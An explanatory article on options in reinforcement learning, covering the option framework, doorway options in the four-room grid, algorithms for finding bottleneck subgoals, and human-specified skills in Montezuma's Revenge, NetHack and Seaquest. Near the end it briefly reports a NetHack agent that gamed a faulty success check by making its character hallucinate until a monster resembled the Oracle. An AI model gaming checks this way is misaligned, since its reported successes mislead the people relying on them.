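# Options in reinforcement learning: specified by hand or discovered from the graph Laplacian

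## What an option is and why the framework takes options as given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard formulation, the agent makes a decision at every time step, such as one joystick move in a video game or one command to a motor. An option is a longer course of action, such as crossing a room or docking with a battery charger, that the agent can choose as one decision. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the idea its present form in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it remains the most widely used formalism for actions that last many time steps.

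Sutton, Precup and Singh showed how an agent can learn and plan with a set of options it already has. They left open where a good set comes from. People can write the options themselves, or an algorithm can construct them from the agent's experience. The second approach is called option discovery.

### Decisions that last one step

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the expected reward for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Each action in $A$ is a primitive action, meaning that it lasts one time step.

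A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there, and an action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$ first. Q-learning, the best-known method for estimating the action values of an optimal policy, makes one correction after every step. If action $a$ took the agent from $s$ to $s'$ and earned the reward $r$, the correction is

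$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the best estimate at the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of this difference to correct. In this basic form, each correction passes information about a reward back by only one state, so learning is slow when the reward is hundreds of steps away.

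### The option triple

An option $o$ is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi$ selects actions while the option runs. The termination function $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$.

In one example from the 1999 article, a robot docks with a battery charger. The initiation set could be all states in which the robot can see the charger. The policy is a docking controller that an engineer wrote. The termination function equals 1 when the robot has docked or the charger is out of sight. Because the option can never run outside its initiation set, the engineer need not specify what the controller should do there.

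A primitive action can be treated as an option that can start wherever the action is available, always selects that action, and ends after one step because $\beta = 1$ everywhere. An agent can therefore choose from a single set that contains both one-step and many-step options.

A policy over options, usually written $\mu$, chooses from that menu. Under the standard scheme, call-and-return execution, $\mu$ picks an option whose initiation set contains the current state. The option's own policy then selects every primitive action until the option ends, which happens after each step with probability $\beta(s')$, where $s'$ is the state just reached. Then $\mu$ chooses again. The lecture slides of McGill University's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compare this to a program calling a subroutine, with the option placed on an execution stack and able to call further options.

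Running every option to its end can lengthen the agent's route, as Sutton, Precup and Singh showed in a navigation task. They gave the agent seven controllers, each of which steered it straight to one landmark, and put the goal at one of the landmarks. The best policy that ran every controller to its end needed 600 steps. When the agent could drop a controller as soon as another choice had a higher value, it could turn before reaching a landmark and needed 474. An optimal policy over primitive actions needed 425. They also proved that interrupting options in this way never lowers the value of the original policy over options.

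### Why a fixed set of options gives a semi-Markov decision process

Under call-and-return, the moments at which $\mu$ makes a choice form a sequence of decisions with unequal durations. An existing mathematical model, the semi-Markov decision process, describes such sequences. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has states and actions, but for each state and action it specifies the expected discounted reward until the next decision and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it.

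Sutton, Precup and Singh's first theorem is that any Markov decision process, together with any set of options on it, forms a semi-Markov decision process if the agent chooses only among those options and runs each to its end. The states are unchanged and the options serve as the actions. After option $o$ starts in state $s$, what happens depends on the environment's transition probabilities and the option's policy and termination function, none of which refers to anything before the option started. So $s$ and $o$ determine the probabilities of the reward along the way, the final state and the duration, which is all the definition of a semi-Markov decision process requires.

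Those probabilities make up the option's model, which has two parts. If $k$ is the (random) number of steps the option lasts, the reward model is

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} \mid o \text{ starts in } s \text{ at time } t\right]$$

and the transition model is

$$p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid o \text{ starts in } s).$$

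The transition model discounts the probability of ending in each state by the time the option takes to get there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an option that always ends in $s'$ after ten steps has $p(s' \mid s,o) = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, because the value of $s'$ is discounted once for each of the ten steps.

The option value $Q(s,o)$ is the expected return from starting $o$ in $s$ and letting the policy over options choose from then on. For the best policy that uses only options from the set $O$, it satisfies an equation of the same shape as for primitive actions:

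$$Q^*_O(s,o) = r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o) \max_{o' \in O} Q^*_O(s',o')$$

A planner can start from arbitrary values, apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and converge on $Q^*_O$. Each application carries value across the whole length of an option, so in the four-room grid of the 1999 article, planning advanced room by room instead of cell by cell. $Q^*_O$ gives the best return available with the set $O$. That return may fall short of the true optimum if $O$ omits some primitive actions.

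### Learning at the end of an option, or at every step

An agent without a model can learn option values from experience, and Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, divide the methods for doing so by when the update happens. Inter-option methods wait until the option ends. The agent notes where it started, where it finished, the discounted reward $r$ it collected and the number of steps $k$, and makes one correction:

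$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

An option that runs for twenty steps yields one training example, for that option in the state where it started. The agent learns nothing about the option from the nineteen states in between.

Intra-option methods update after every primitive action. Suppose the agent moves left in some state. Every option whose policy would also have moved left there can learn from that step, whether or not it was running. The value at the next state then has to allow for two possibilities, that the option goes on or that it stops and the agent picks the best one available:

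$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s') \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

The correction moves $Q(s,o)$ towards the one-step reward plus $\gamma U(s',o)$. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that the estimates converge to $Q^*_O$ for options with deterministic policies, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent never has to execute the options themselves. The proof assumes that an option's behaviour depends only on the current state. An option with a time limit breaks that assumption because when it ends depends on how long it has been running, and it may have to finish before the agent can learn from it. However, Klissarov and Precup (2021) observed in *Flexible Option Learning* that many recent methods still updated only the option that was currently executing.

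### What options should bring, and what they cost

The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), lists the benefits researchers hope to get from options. Exploration should improve, because an agent that commits to crossing a room reaches places it seldom would by choosing one step at a time. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later reward, should get easier with a few long decisions to consider instead of hundreds of short ones. A skill such as opening doors can transfer to a new task. Planning needs fewer applications of the model to look equally far ahead, so less of the model's error accumulates. People may also find it easier to follow a robot that chooses "reach the stairs" than one that chooses joint forces, though Klissarov and colleagues caution that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour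 people can interpret.

The evidence that options help is strongest for exploration. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) analyses deterministic environments in which the only reward is for reaching a goal. It measures how hard it is to learn from experience already gathered by multiplying the number of available actions by the average length of the shortest solution. Options shorten solutions but add actions. Adding four options to four primitive actions doubles the number of actions, so the average shortest solution must fall below half its original length before this measure improves. The paper also measures exploration difficulty, which depends on how likely random behaviour is to reach the goal, and proves that options are better suited to lowering this second measure. A weighted combination of the two measures correlated with the amount of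 experience that four learning algorithms needed in four small environments, in most cases at around 0.7 or above.

Even that benefit can reverse. An agent choosing at random among primitive actions and options is repeatedly carried to the states where the options end, and if the goal is elsewhere, choosing one option undoes many steps of progress. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, found that for this reason, sensible options with correctly solved policies could make an agent learn more slowly than plain Q-learning.

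Options also take resources to obtain. Specifying them by hand takes design effort, and the design may not suit the task. Discovering them with an algorithm takes experience and computation, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a problem's structure can take more of both than solving the problem directly. In that case, discovery is worthwhile only if the agent can reuse what it found, say over many tasks. Discovery can also produce too many options. According to Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, existing algorithms tend to produce options that work only in narrow regions, and their growing number eventually overwhelms the agent and slows its learning on the task.

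### Why the 1999 article left the choice of options open

Sutton, Precup and Singh wanted the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that would give a general treatment of extended actions, without committing to any one account of hierarchy. According to the abstract of the 1998 technical report that preceded their article, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, options "may be given a priori, learned by experience, or both". The article includes a method for learning an option's policy, in which a designer assigns a value to each state where the option may end and the agent uses Q-learning to learn to end in a high-value one. But the designer still picks those states, and the researchers wrote that they "do not address the larger question of the source of the subgoals".

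The framework's mathematics does not depend on where options come from. The theorem holds for any set of options, good or useless, and the convergence results require only that the set stays fixed while the agent learns. Discovering options during learning breaks that condition. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) describe an agent that keeps revising its options as it plays. One of the biggest challenges they name is that a behaviour that earned reward earlier may no longer be available through the same option.

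A deeper difficulty is that the task alone does not determine which options are good. The 1999 article notes that "one can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions". Every set that contains all the primitive actions therefore has the same optimal return, so comparing optimal returns cannot rank the sets. They differ in how much work it takes to reach that return. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway, where a field of penalty cells lies between the start and the hallway. One option takes the shortest path to the hallway, straight through the penalties. Another ends in the same hallway but goes around them. Planning reached the optimal policy in every case, but compared with using primitive actions alone, it was much faster with the detour option and slower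 with the shortest-path option.

If the options are unrestricted, searching for the set that minimises effort has a trivial answer. As Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, the best option is the one whose policy is already the optimal policy, and finding it means solving the task. There are also far too many options to try one at a time. With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $m^n$ deterministic policies, $2^n$ initiation sets and $2^n$ all-or-nothing termination rules, which for a grid of 100 cells and four moves comes to more than $10^{120}$ triples. Many of them behave identically, but the number is still too large to search, and the agent needs a set of options, not just one.

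Jinnai and colleagues considered only options with one starting state and one ending state, and asked for the smallest set that lets planning finish within a given number of passes over the states. The problem is still NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. They built approximation algorithms, but these take more computation than solving the original task, so their use is in judging other methods.

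Methods that discover options therefore search a much smaller space. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues describes the usual restrictions. Each option has its own objective, and ordinary reinforcement learning turns that objective into a policy. Every option can start in any state and ends with a constant probability $1/H$ at each step, so it lasts $H$ steps on average. This mainly leaves the objectives to be chosen. A designer can specify them, or an algorithm can compute them from the agent's experience, for instance by using the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the connections between states.

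## Doorway options in the four-room grid

The standard example of hand-written options comes from the 1999 article, in which Sutton and colleagues wrote one option for each way out of each room in a four-room maze. The maze is small enough that a reader can follow the arithmetic of planning cell by cell. Researchers have reused it ever since, including in work on option-critic, a method that learns options from reward.

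### The grid and its eight options

Walls divide the grid into four rooms, two above and two below. A doorway one cell wide (the article calls it a hallway) connects each pair of neighbouring rooms, making four doorways. Each of the 104 open cells is a state. The agent can choose to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three with probability 1/9. If a wall is in the way, it stays where it is.

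Every room has two options, one for each of its doorways. Let $R$ be the set of cells in a room with doorways $d$ and $d'$. The option that leads to $d$ has the initiation set and termination function

$$I = R \cup \{d'\}, \qquad \beta(s) = 0 \text{ if } s \in R, \quad \beta(s) = 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The option's policy assigns one move to each cell in $I$. The moves follow a shortest path to $d$ while minimizing the risk of slipping into $d'$. Because $\beta$ equals 1 everywhere outside the room, the option ends when the agent reaches $d$ or slips into $d'$.

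The initiation set includes $d'$ so that the agent can chain options. When it reaches a doorway, it can immediately choose to cross either adjacent room. Every cell therefore has exactly two of the eight options available.

Sutton and colleagues also gave the planner each option's exact model, so the planning results below measure how much good options help when the agent does not have to learn the options or their models.

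### How value spreads when the goal is a doorway

In the first planning task, the goal is the doorway between the two right-hand rooms. Taking any action there ends the episode with a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The planner starts with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. On each pass over the grid, it recomputes every cell's value from the values of the previous pass.

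With only primitive actions, the planner's first pass gives the cell directly below the goal a value of $0.9 \times 2/3 \times 1 = 0.6$, because the action "up" reaches the goal with probability 2/3. Cells farther away stay at 0 because their neighbours had no value on the previous pass. On the second pass, the next cell down gets $0.9 \times 2/3 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Value advances one cell per pass, so after two passes most of the grid is still at 0.

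Suppose the planner uses only the doorway options. Every cell in the two right-hand rooms has an option that leads to the goal, so the first pass gives all of them a value. If the option took exactly eight steps from some cell, that cell's value would be $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. The far doorways of the two rooms also get values on this pass, since the options can start there too. On the second pass, the cells in the left-hand rooms get values from the options that lead to those doorways. The planner then has an optimal policy for the whole grid, and later passes change the values only slightly.

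Each pass also takes less computation, because the planner compares two options per cell instead of four actions, and an option usually has two possible end states while an action has four. Sutton and colleagues warn that such savings are not guaranteed, and cite earlier work in which extra options slowed planning because the initial values were too high.

### A goal inside a room

A goal at a doorway suits these options unusually well, so Sutton and colleagues also put the goal in the middle of a room. Because none of the doorway options ends at this goal, they cannot solve the task reliably alone, and the planner used all eight together with the four primitive actions.

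In the first two passes, value spread outwards one cell at a time, through primitive actions only. By then it had reached the nearest doorway, and from the third pass the doorway options spread it room by room. After the fourth pass, the values were close to correct everywhere. With primitive actions alone, only cells within a few steps of the goal would have had any value by that time. The third pass also produced a roundabout plan for one corner of the grid, going to a doorway first and then back to the goal. The fourth pass replaced it with a more direct route.

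An agent then learned both tasks by Q-learning, without models. It started each episode in the upper-left corner and made a random choice 10% of the time. With doorway options, it reached the goal much sooner than with primitive actions alone, even in the first episode. When the goal was a doorway, this advantage lasted throughout the experiment. When the goal was inside a room, the agent with only doorway options did worst in the long run, because it reached the goal only when a slip between doorways took it there. The agent with both doorway options and primitive actions still learned faster than the one with primitive actions alone, but by a smaller margin.

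### Improving options that someone has supplied

Two parts of the 1999 article relax the assumption that the designer's options are fixed. One is interruption, in which the agent stops following option $o$ in any state $s$ where the value of continuing, $Q^\mu(s,o)$, is lower than the value of choosing again with the policy over options $\mu$.

The proof that interruption never makes the policy worse starts with an agent that uses one interrupted option and then returns to the old policy. If the agent never reaches a state where it would interrupt, nothing changes. If it does, it replaces a continuation of value $Q^\mu(s,o)$ with a choice of higher value. One interrupted option is therefore at least as good as the original, and applying the argument to each later choice extends the result to the whole policy.

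Interrupting options can save many steps when they end at poor stopping points. In one test, the agent had to move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brought the mass to rest at position 1, and the other, which worked from any position beyond 0.5, brought it to rest at 2. Running the first controller to its end meant almost stopping halfway, and the trip took over 200 steps. With interruption, it took 121.

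The other part is the method for learning an option's policy from values that the designer assigns to its end states. Sutton and colleagues gave the target doorway a value of 1 and everything else outside the room, including its other doorway, a value of 0. The agent moved at random with no task goal, and its learned values for the doorway options steadily approached the correct ones. In a separate experiment, an agent that knew the options' policies also learned their models from random behaviour, and it learned much faster when it updated after every step than when it waited for each option to end.

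### When doorway options slow learning

Jong and colleagues used the same layout for a harder task. The agent's moves were a little more reliable, with an 80% chance of going in the intended direction. The agent started somewhere in the upper-left room, and the goal was near the lower-right corner, at least five steps from every doorway. There were four options, one per doorway, and each could start from any cell except its own doorway.

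The experiment compared four agents over 50 runs each. The first used plain Q-learning. The second had all four options, with optimal policies, from the start. It learned most slowly because randomly chosen options kept taking it back to a doorway. In most cells, four of its eight choices were options, so the chance that five random choices in a row were all primitive actions was 1 in 32, and those five moves also had to lead to the goal.

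The other two agents had restricted access to the same options. One received them only after 20 episodes, when it already had rough values for the cells, and then improved rapidly. The other had them from the start but could not use them in the goal's room, and it also beat Q-learning. The second restriction requires knowing which room contains the goal, which a designer may know but a learning agent does not.

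In the 1999 experiments, mixing options with primitive actions helped even when the goal was inside a room. The difference probably comes from the set-up. The 1999 goal was two moves from a doorway, and the options led only to the doorways of the agent's current room. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that doorway options slow random exploration of this grid.

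Jong and colleagues then tried a common remedy for poor exploration, setting all initial values too high so that the agent tries everything. Options no longer hurt learning but did not help it. Even an agent with an option that led optimally to the goal learned no faster than plain Q-learning. To settle on that option, the agent first had to learn that no other choice was better, which took as much experience as learning without options.

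Options did help when they replaced primitive actions. One agent was limited to options until it reached the last room, and to primitive actions inside it. It learned very quickly because it never had to explore the individual cells of the other three rooms. This again relied on the designer knowing where the goal was.

### Searching for doorways by algorithm

A doorway is an example of a bottleneck state, one that joins well-connected regions of the state space. People seem quite good at spotting such states, according to McGill University lecture slides, but an algorithm needs a criterion it can compute. In a common approach described in the survey by Klissarov and colleagues, the algorithm scores the states the agent has visited and picks the best ones as subgoals. It then trains an option for each subgoal, using an intrinsic reward (one the agent computes for itself) for arriving there.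 The methods differ mainly in how they score states.

**Diverse density.** McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that are common on successful trajectories and absent from failed ones. In the version for small grids that Klissarov and colleagues describe, the algorithm first computes $f_i(s)$, the fraction of trajectory $i$'s steps that the agent spent in state $s$. The score of $s$ is then

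$$\prod_{i \text{ successful}} f_i(s) \;\times \prod_{j \text{ failed}} \bigl[1 - f_j(s)\bigr]$$

States that score above a threshold become subgoals.

The score's main weakness is that it isn't very useful until the agent has solved the task, usually many times. It also depends on which goal the agent was pursuing, and Şimşek and Barto (2008) point out in *Skill characterization based on betweenness* that it misses any bottleneck that is not on the way to that goal. Taken literally, the formula also has a problem in the four-room grid. Two routes lead from the upper-left room to the lower-right one, so once the agent has succeeded by both, no doorway is on every successful trajectory and every doorway scores 0.

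Jong and colleagues also question where the benefit comes from. McGovern and Barto's agent learned its option policies by experience replay, which stores past steps and applies the learning update to them again. One of their comparison agents created no options and only replayed the experience from the states where the option could have started, and it did equally well. Jong and colleagues repeated the comparison in the four-room grid, giving one agent the true doorways as subgoals after 20 episodes. An agent that only replayed its experience showed the same improvement.

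*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) uses all the agent's transitions, whether or not they led to success. The algorithm builds a state graph, with a node for each visited state and an arc for each observed transition. The capacity of the arc from $i$ to $j$ is the fraction of visits to $i$ that went on to $j$. The algorithm then picks a source state and a target state and finds the minimum cut, the set of arcs with the smallest total capacity whose removal cuts the target off from the source.

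Not every minimum cut is interesting, since the cheapest one may just slice off a corner. The algorithm therefore computes a quality score. If the cut splits the states into sets $N_s$ and $N_t$ with $A$ arcs between them, the score is

$$\frac{|N_s|\,|N_t|}{A}$$

A cut through a single arc between two rooms of 50 cells scores 2,500. A cut through the two arcs that connect a corner cell to the other 99 cells scores about 50. If the score is high enough, the states just across the cut become subgoals.

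In a two-room maze, Q-Cut noticeably improved learning within two or three episodes. Menache and colleagues say diverse density took about 25 episodes in the same maze. But they compared Q-Cut with standard Q-learning, and Q-Cut learned its option policies by replay, so some of the gain may again have come from replay.

The method's main weakness is that someone must choose the source and target to suit the task, and in the two-room experiments the target was the goal itself. Cuts across the whole graph also become less likely to find good bottlenecks as the graph grows. Menache and colleagues responded with Segmented Q-Cut, which divides the graph at each bottleneck it finds and searches the pieces separately. In a six-room maze, it found its first three bottlenecks by the middle of the second episode on average.

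**Betweenness.** Şimşek and Barto argued that a doorway is useful because it is on the way between many pairs of places, and that cutting a graph in two captures this only indirectly. They scored each state $v$ by

$$\sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ counts the shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ counts only the ones that go through $v$. The weight $w_{st}$ reflects how much that journey matters. Subgoals are the states that score higher than their immediate neighbours. If one doorway joins two rooms of 50 cells, it is on every shortest path between them, which covers 5,000 ordered pairs of cells. In their own two-room grid, the cells on either side of the doorway scored slightly higher than the doorway itself, presumably because they are also on paths within their own rooms.

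Betweenness also picks out useful states that do not separate two regions. In a test grid with an extra action that jumped between two distant cells, those two cells scored highest. In tic-tac-toe, with weight only on paths that ended in a win, the highest-scoring states were those where the player could set up a double threat. In a standard taxi task, the subgoals closely resembled skills that researchers had written by hand, such as driving to the passenger or to the destination.

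Şimşek and Barto tested the options in a two-room grid on 100 tasks, each with a randomly placed goal. The options sped up learning considerably, far more than options with randomly chosen subgoals did. The agent received the options ready-made, with optimal policies, so the learning curves don't include the work of finding them.

The method's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Computing betweenness requires the complete state graph, and on an unweighted graph it takes time that grows with the number of states times the number of transitions. Şimşek and Barto also tried a version that needs less computation, which builds a small graph from each 1,000 steps of random wandering. A state becomes a subgoal if it has appeared in at least ten of these graphs and was a local maximum of betweenness in at least a fifth of them. In 100 trials of 40,000 steps each, this version identified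 the doorways of a six-room grid, though its graphs still had a separate node for every state the agent had visited.

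## Subgoals and skills specified by people in large games

A video game has too many distinct screens for an algorithm to search a graph of them for doorways, but a person who knows the game can list the places worth reaching and the skills worth having. The designers of large systems have usually done so. Lintunen and Machado note that reinforcement learning agents have mastered real-time strategy games, steered balloons through the stratosphere and beaten elite athletes, and that people engineered the longer actions for those that act on several time scales. Designers have given agents this knowledge as lists of objects on the screen, descriptions in English, and rules in code.

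### Reaching objects in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a series of rooms. To earn the first 100 points, the explorer must climb down ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key. Opening a door with the key earns another 300. An agent that tries moves at random almost never reaches the key, so it has almost no reward to learn from. The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values from pixels, scored 0. The best comparable system of the time, Gorila, averaged 4.16.

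In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) applied h-DQN, which stacks two deep Q-networks, to Montezuma's Revenge. The upper network, the meta-controller, looks at the last four frames and picks a goal, such as the key or a ladder. The lower network, the controller, receives the same frames plus a mask showing where the goal is, and chooses joystick moves until the explorer reaches the goal or the episode ends. Then the meta-controller picks again. An internal critic gives the controller an intrinsic reward when the explorer reaches the goal, and only the meta-controller learns from the game's points.

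Each goal therefore defines an option that can start anywhere and ends when the explorer reaches the goal. All the options share one controller network, so learning to reach one ladder can help with the others. The meta-controller moves its estimate $Q_2(s,g)$ for goal $g$ towards

$$F + \gamma \max_{g'} Q_2(s', g')$$

where $F$ is the number of points collected while pursuing $g$, and $s'$ is the state where the pursuit ended. Unlike the standard update for options, this one applies the discount $\gamma$ once per goal, however many steps the goal took.

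Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the idea without neural networks on a chain of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and the episode ends in state 1. It earns 1 if it has visited state 6 on the way and 0.01 otherwise. An attempt to move right takes the agent left half the time. An agent that always tries to go right reaches state 6 before state 1 one time in five, so the best possible average is about 0.21. Q-learning settled at 0.01. An agent that could choose any of the six states as a goal averaged about 0.13, without anyone having to pick out the useful goal for it.

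A screen image has no such short list of states, so Kulkarni and colleagues built an object detector for Montezuma's Revenge that proposed plausible objects. They defined a goal as the explorer reaching one of these objects. For about the first 2.3 million training steps, the meta-controller picked goals at random while the controller learned to reach them. Both networks then learned together for another 2 million steps. The agent mastered easy goals first, such as the middle ladder, and later the key and the lower ladders. By the end it earned around 400 points per episode, which is the value of the key and one door.

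People supplied the candidate objects, the assumption that reaching them is worthwhile, and the test for whether the agent had reached one. The agent learned from pixels how to reach each object and in what order. The scores do not isolate the contribution of the two-level design, because neither DQN nor Gorila had the object detector. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that to play the whole game, the agent would also need to discover objects automatically, remember past events and interrupt options. Ten years later, Wayfarer outscored competing methods on this game with options it had discovered itself. One of them moves the agent right and down ladders, much as h-DQN's ladder goals do.

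### Describing skills in English for NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player descends through more than 50 randomly generated levels to fetch an amulet and bring it back. A winning game lasts tens of thousands of turns or more, and a single mistake can end it. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, specified options for this game by describing them to a language model. They chose five:

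- The Discoverer explores the current level, fights monsters and collects items.
- The Descender finds a staircase and goes down.
- The Ascender finds a staircase and goes up.
- The Merchant sells items to shopkeepers.
- The Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items carry a curse.

Staircases connect levels in NetHack much as doorways connect rooms, and Klissarov and colleagues trace the Descender and Ascender skills back to earlier work on bottleneck states. A sentence or two of English was enough to specify each skill, without a state graph.

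MaestroMotif turns each description into a reward function by a method called Motif. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, reads two short summaries of play and chooses the one that better fits the description. The summaries come from recorded games by people and by an earlier agent, and include the game's messages, the player's level and recent changes in such statistics. A neural network then learns a reward $r$ that predicts the choices:

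$$P(s_1 \text{ preferred to } s_2) = \frac{e^{r(s_1)}}{e^{r(s_1)} + e^{r(s_2)}}$$

If $r(s_1)$ is 2 higher than $r(s_2)$, the formula predicts that the language model will choose $s_1$ about 88% of the time. For most skills, MaestroMotif gives the agent a reward only when its value is in the top 15%. It also divides each reward by the cube of the number of times the agent has met the same observation in the last 20 steps, so repeating an event soon brings almost no reward.

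A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes Python code for the rest of the option triple. One function determines when the Merchant and the Worshipper can start, for instance when a shopkeeper is near, and another determines when each skill stops. The designers also describe a training routine in English (explore each level, go down as far as possible, then come back up), and the model turns it into a policy over options. A single neural network learns all five option policies by reinforcement learning, with a label for the active skill as input.

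After that, a new task needs no more training. A user describes the task, and the 405B model writes a new policy over options in code, tests it and revises it up to three times. One task was to find a side branch called the Gnomish Mines, eat there when hungry, and then reach the Delphi, the level where a character called the Oracle lives. The generated code keeps one flag for having explored the Mines and another for having eaten. It chooses staircases until the agent is in the Mines, runs the Discoverer to find food, and then heads for the Delphi.

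A reader can check this policy because it is code. The published listing sets the "eaten" flag as soon as it selects the Discoverer, whether or not the agent has eaten. MaestroMotif therefore also needs the language model to write code that reads such facts from the game.

Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with three kinds of agent. In the first, Llama chose every primitive action. The second was trained on a single reward for the whole task, derived with Motif. The third was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the task's true reward plus the game score. The trained agents needed several days of GPU time for each task.

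| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained per task | PPO, trained per task | Llama choosing each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach the Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop transactions (average number) | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Items priced (average number) | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
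| Items checked for curses (average number) | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

MaestroMotif also completed the Delphi-and-food task in 7.9% of games. On two other tasks that required several goals in order, it succeeded in 24.8% and 7.1% of games. Motif and the Llama agent never completed any of the three.

Klissarov and colleagues tested whether MaestroMotif did better simply because its designers gave it more information. They gave the Llama agent and Motif all the same prompts, including the skill descriptions and the generated code. Llama's success rate at reaching the Gnomish Mines rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%, and Motif's stayed at 9%. Dividing the task into separately rewarded skills therefore seems to matter more than the extra information.

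The agent failed to learn most of the skills when it trained each one in separate episodes. When it alternated between skills within an episode, it first learned to explore and use stairs, which took it to the shops and altars where it could practise the others.

The agent learned its option policies and reward functions, but people supplied more than the five descriptions. They wrote the training routine and explained how the dungeon's branches connect. For the food task, they also wrote in the prompt that running the Discoverer in the Mines would find food, and advised going straight to the Delphi afterwards. They changed the game's controls so that one command eats or drinks a random item. The success rates cover only the early part of the game.

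An agent can also satisfy a reward in ways its designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier agent trained with Motif whose task was to stand next to the Oracle. The agent made its character hallucinate, which changes how monsters look, until a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. The game environment checked only the symbol on the screen, so it recorded a success. The faulty check was part of the original task, not the language model's reward, but Motif's creators suspected that this reward had made the agent explore widely enough to find the flaw.

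### Readable rules that choose a skill at every step

MaestroMotif's policy over options is readable, but each skill runs until its stopping code ends it. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, describe NEXUS, which chooses a skill afresh at every time step. Their main example is Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent has three skills, and these rules choose between them:

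1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The first rule that applies selects the skill, so an observer can always tell why a skill is active. Each skill has its own network and reward, and all the skills learn from every step by intra-option learning. Selecting a skill again at every step lets the agent drop a rescue as soon as a shark approaches, but the policy over options then makes as many decisions as an agent without options.

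Emunds and colleagues also built a neural version, in which a network uses the game's points to learn which skill to choose. In their mixed version, rules list the skills allowed in the current situation and a network picks the one with the highest estimated value. A person can then see which skills were allowed, but not why the network picked a particular one.

Emunds and colleagues measured how readable the rules are by counting the rules, their conditions, and the checks needed per decision. NUDGE, an earlier method whose rules choose primitive actions, needs 16 rules with 46 conditions for Seaquest, and an average of 23.6 checks per decision if every rule is equally likely to apply. The four NEXUS rules have four conditions and need three checks. These figures leave out the skills, which remain opaque neural networks, and Emunds and colleagues did not test whether people understand the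 agent better.

The next table gives average scores for Seaquest and Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to rescue her child. NEXUS extends PQN with skills, and BlendRL is another earlier method that combines rules with neural networks.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Seaquest score, enemies removed | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
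| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 84% |
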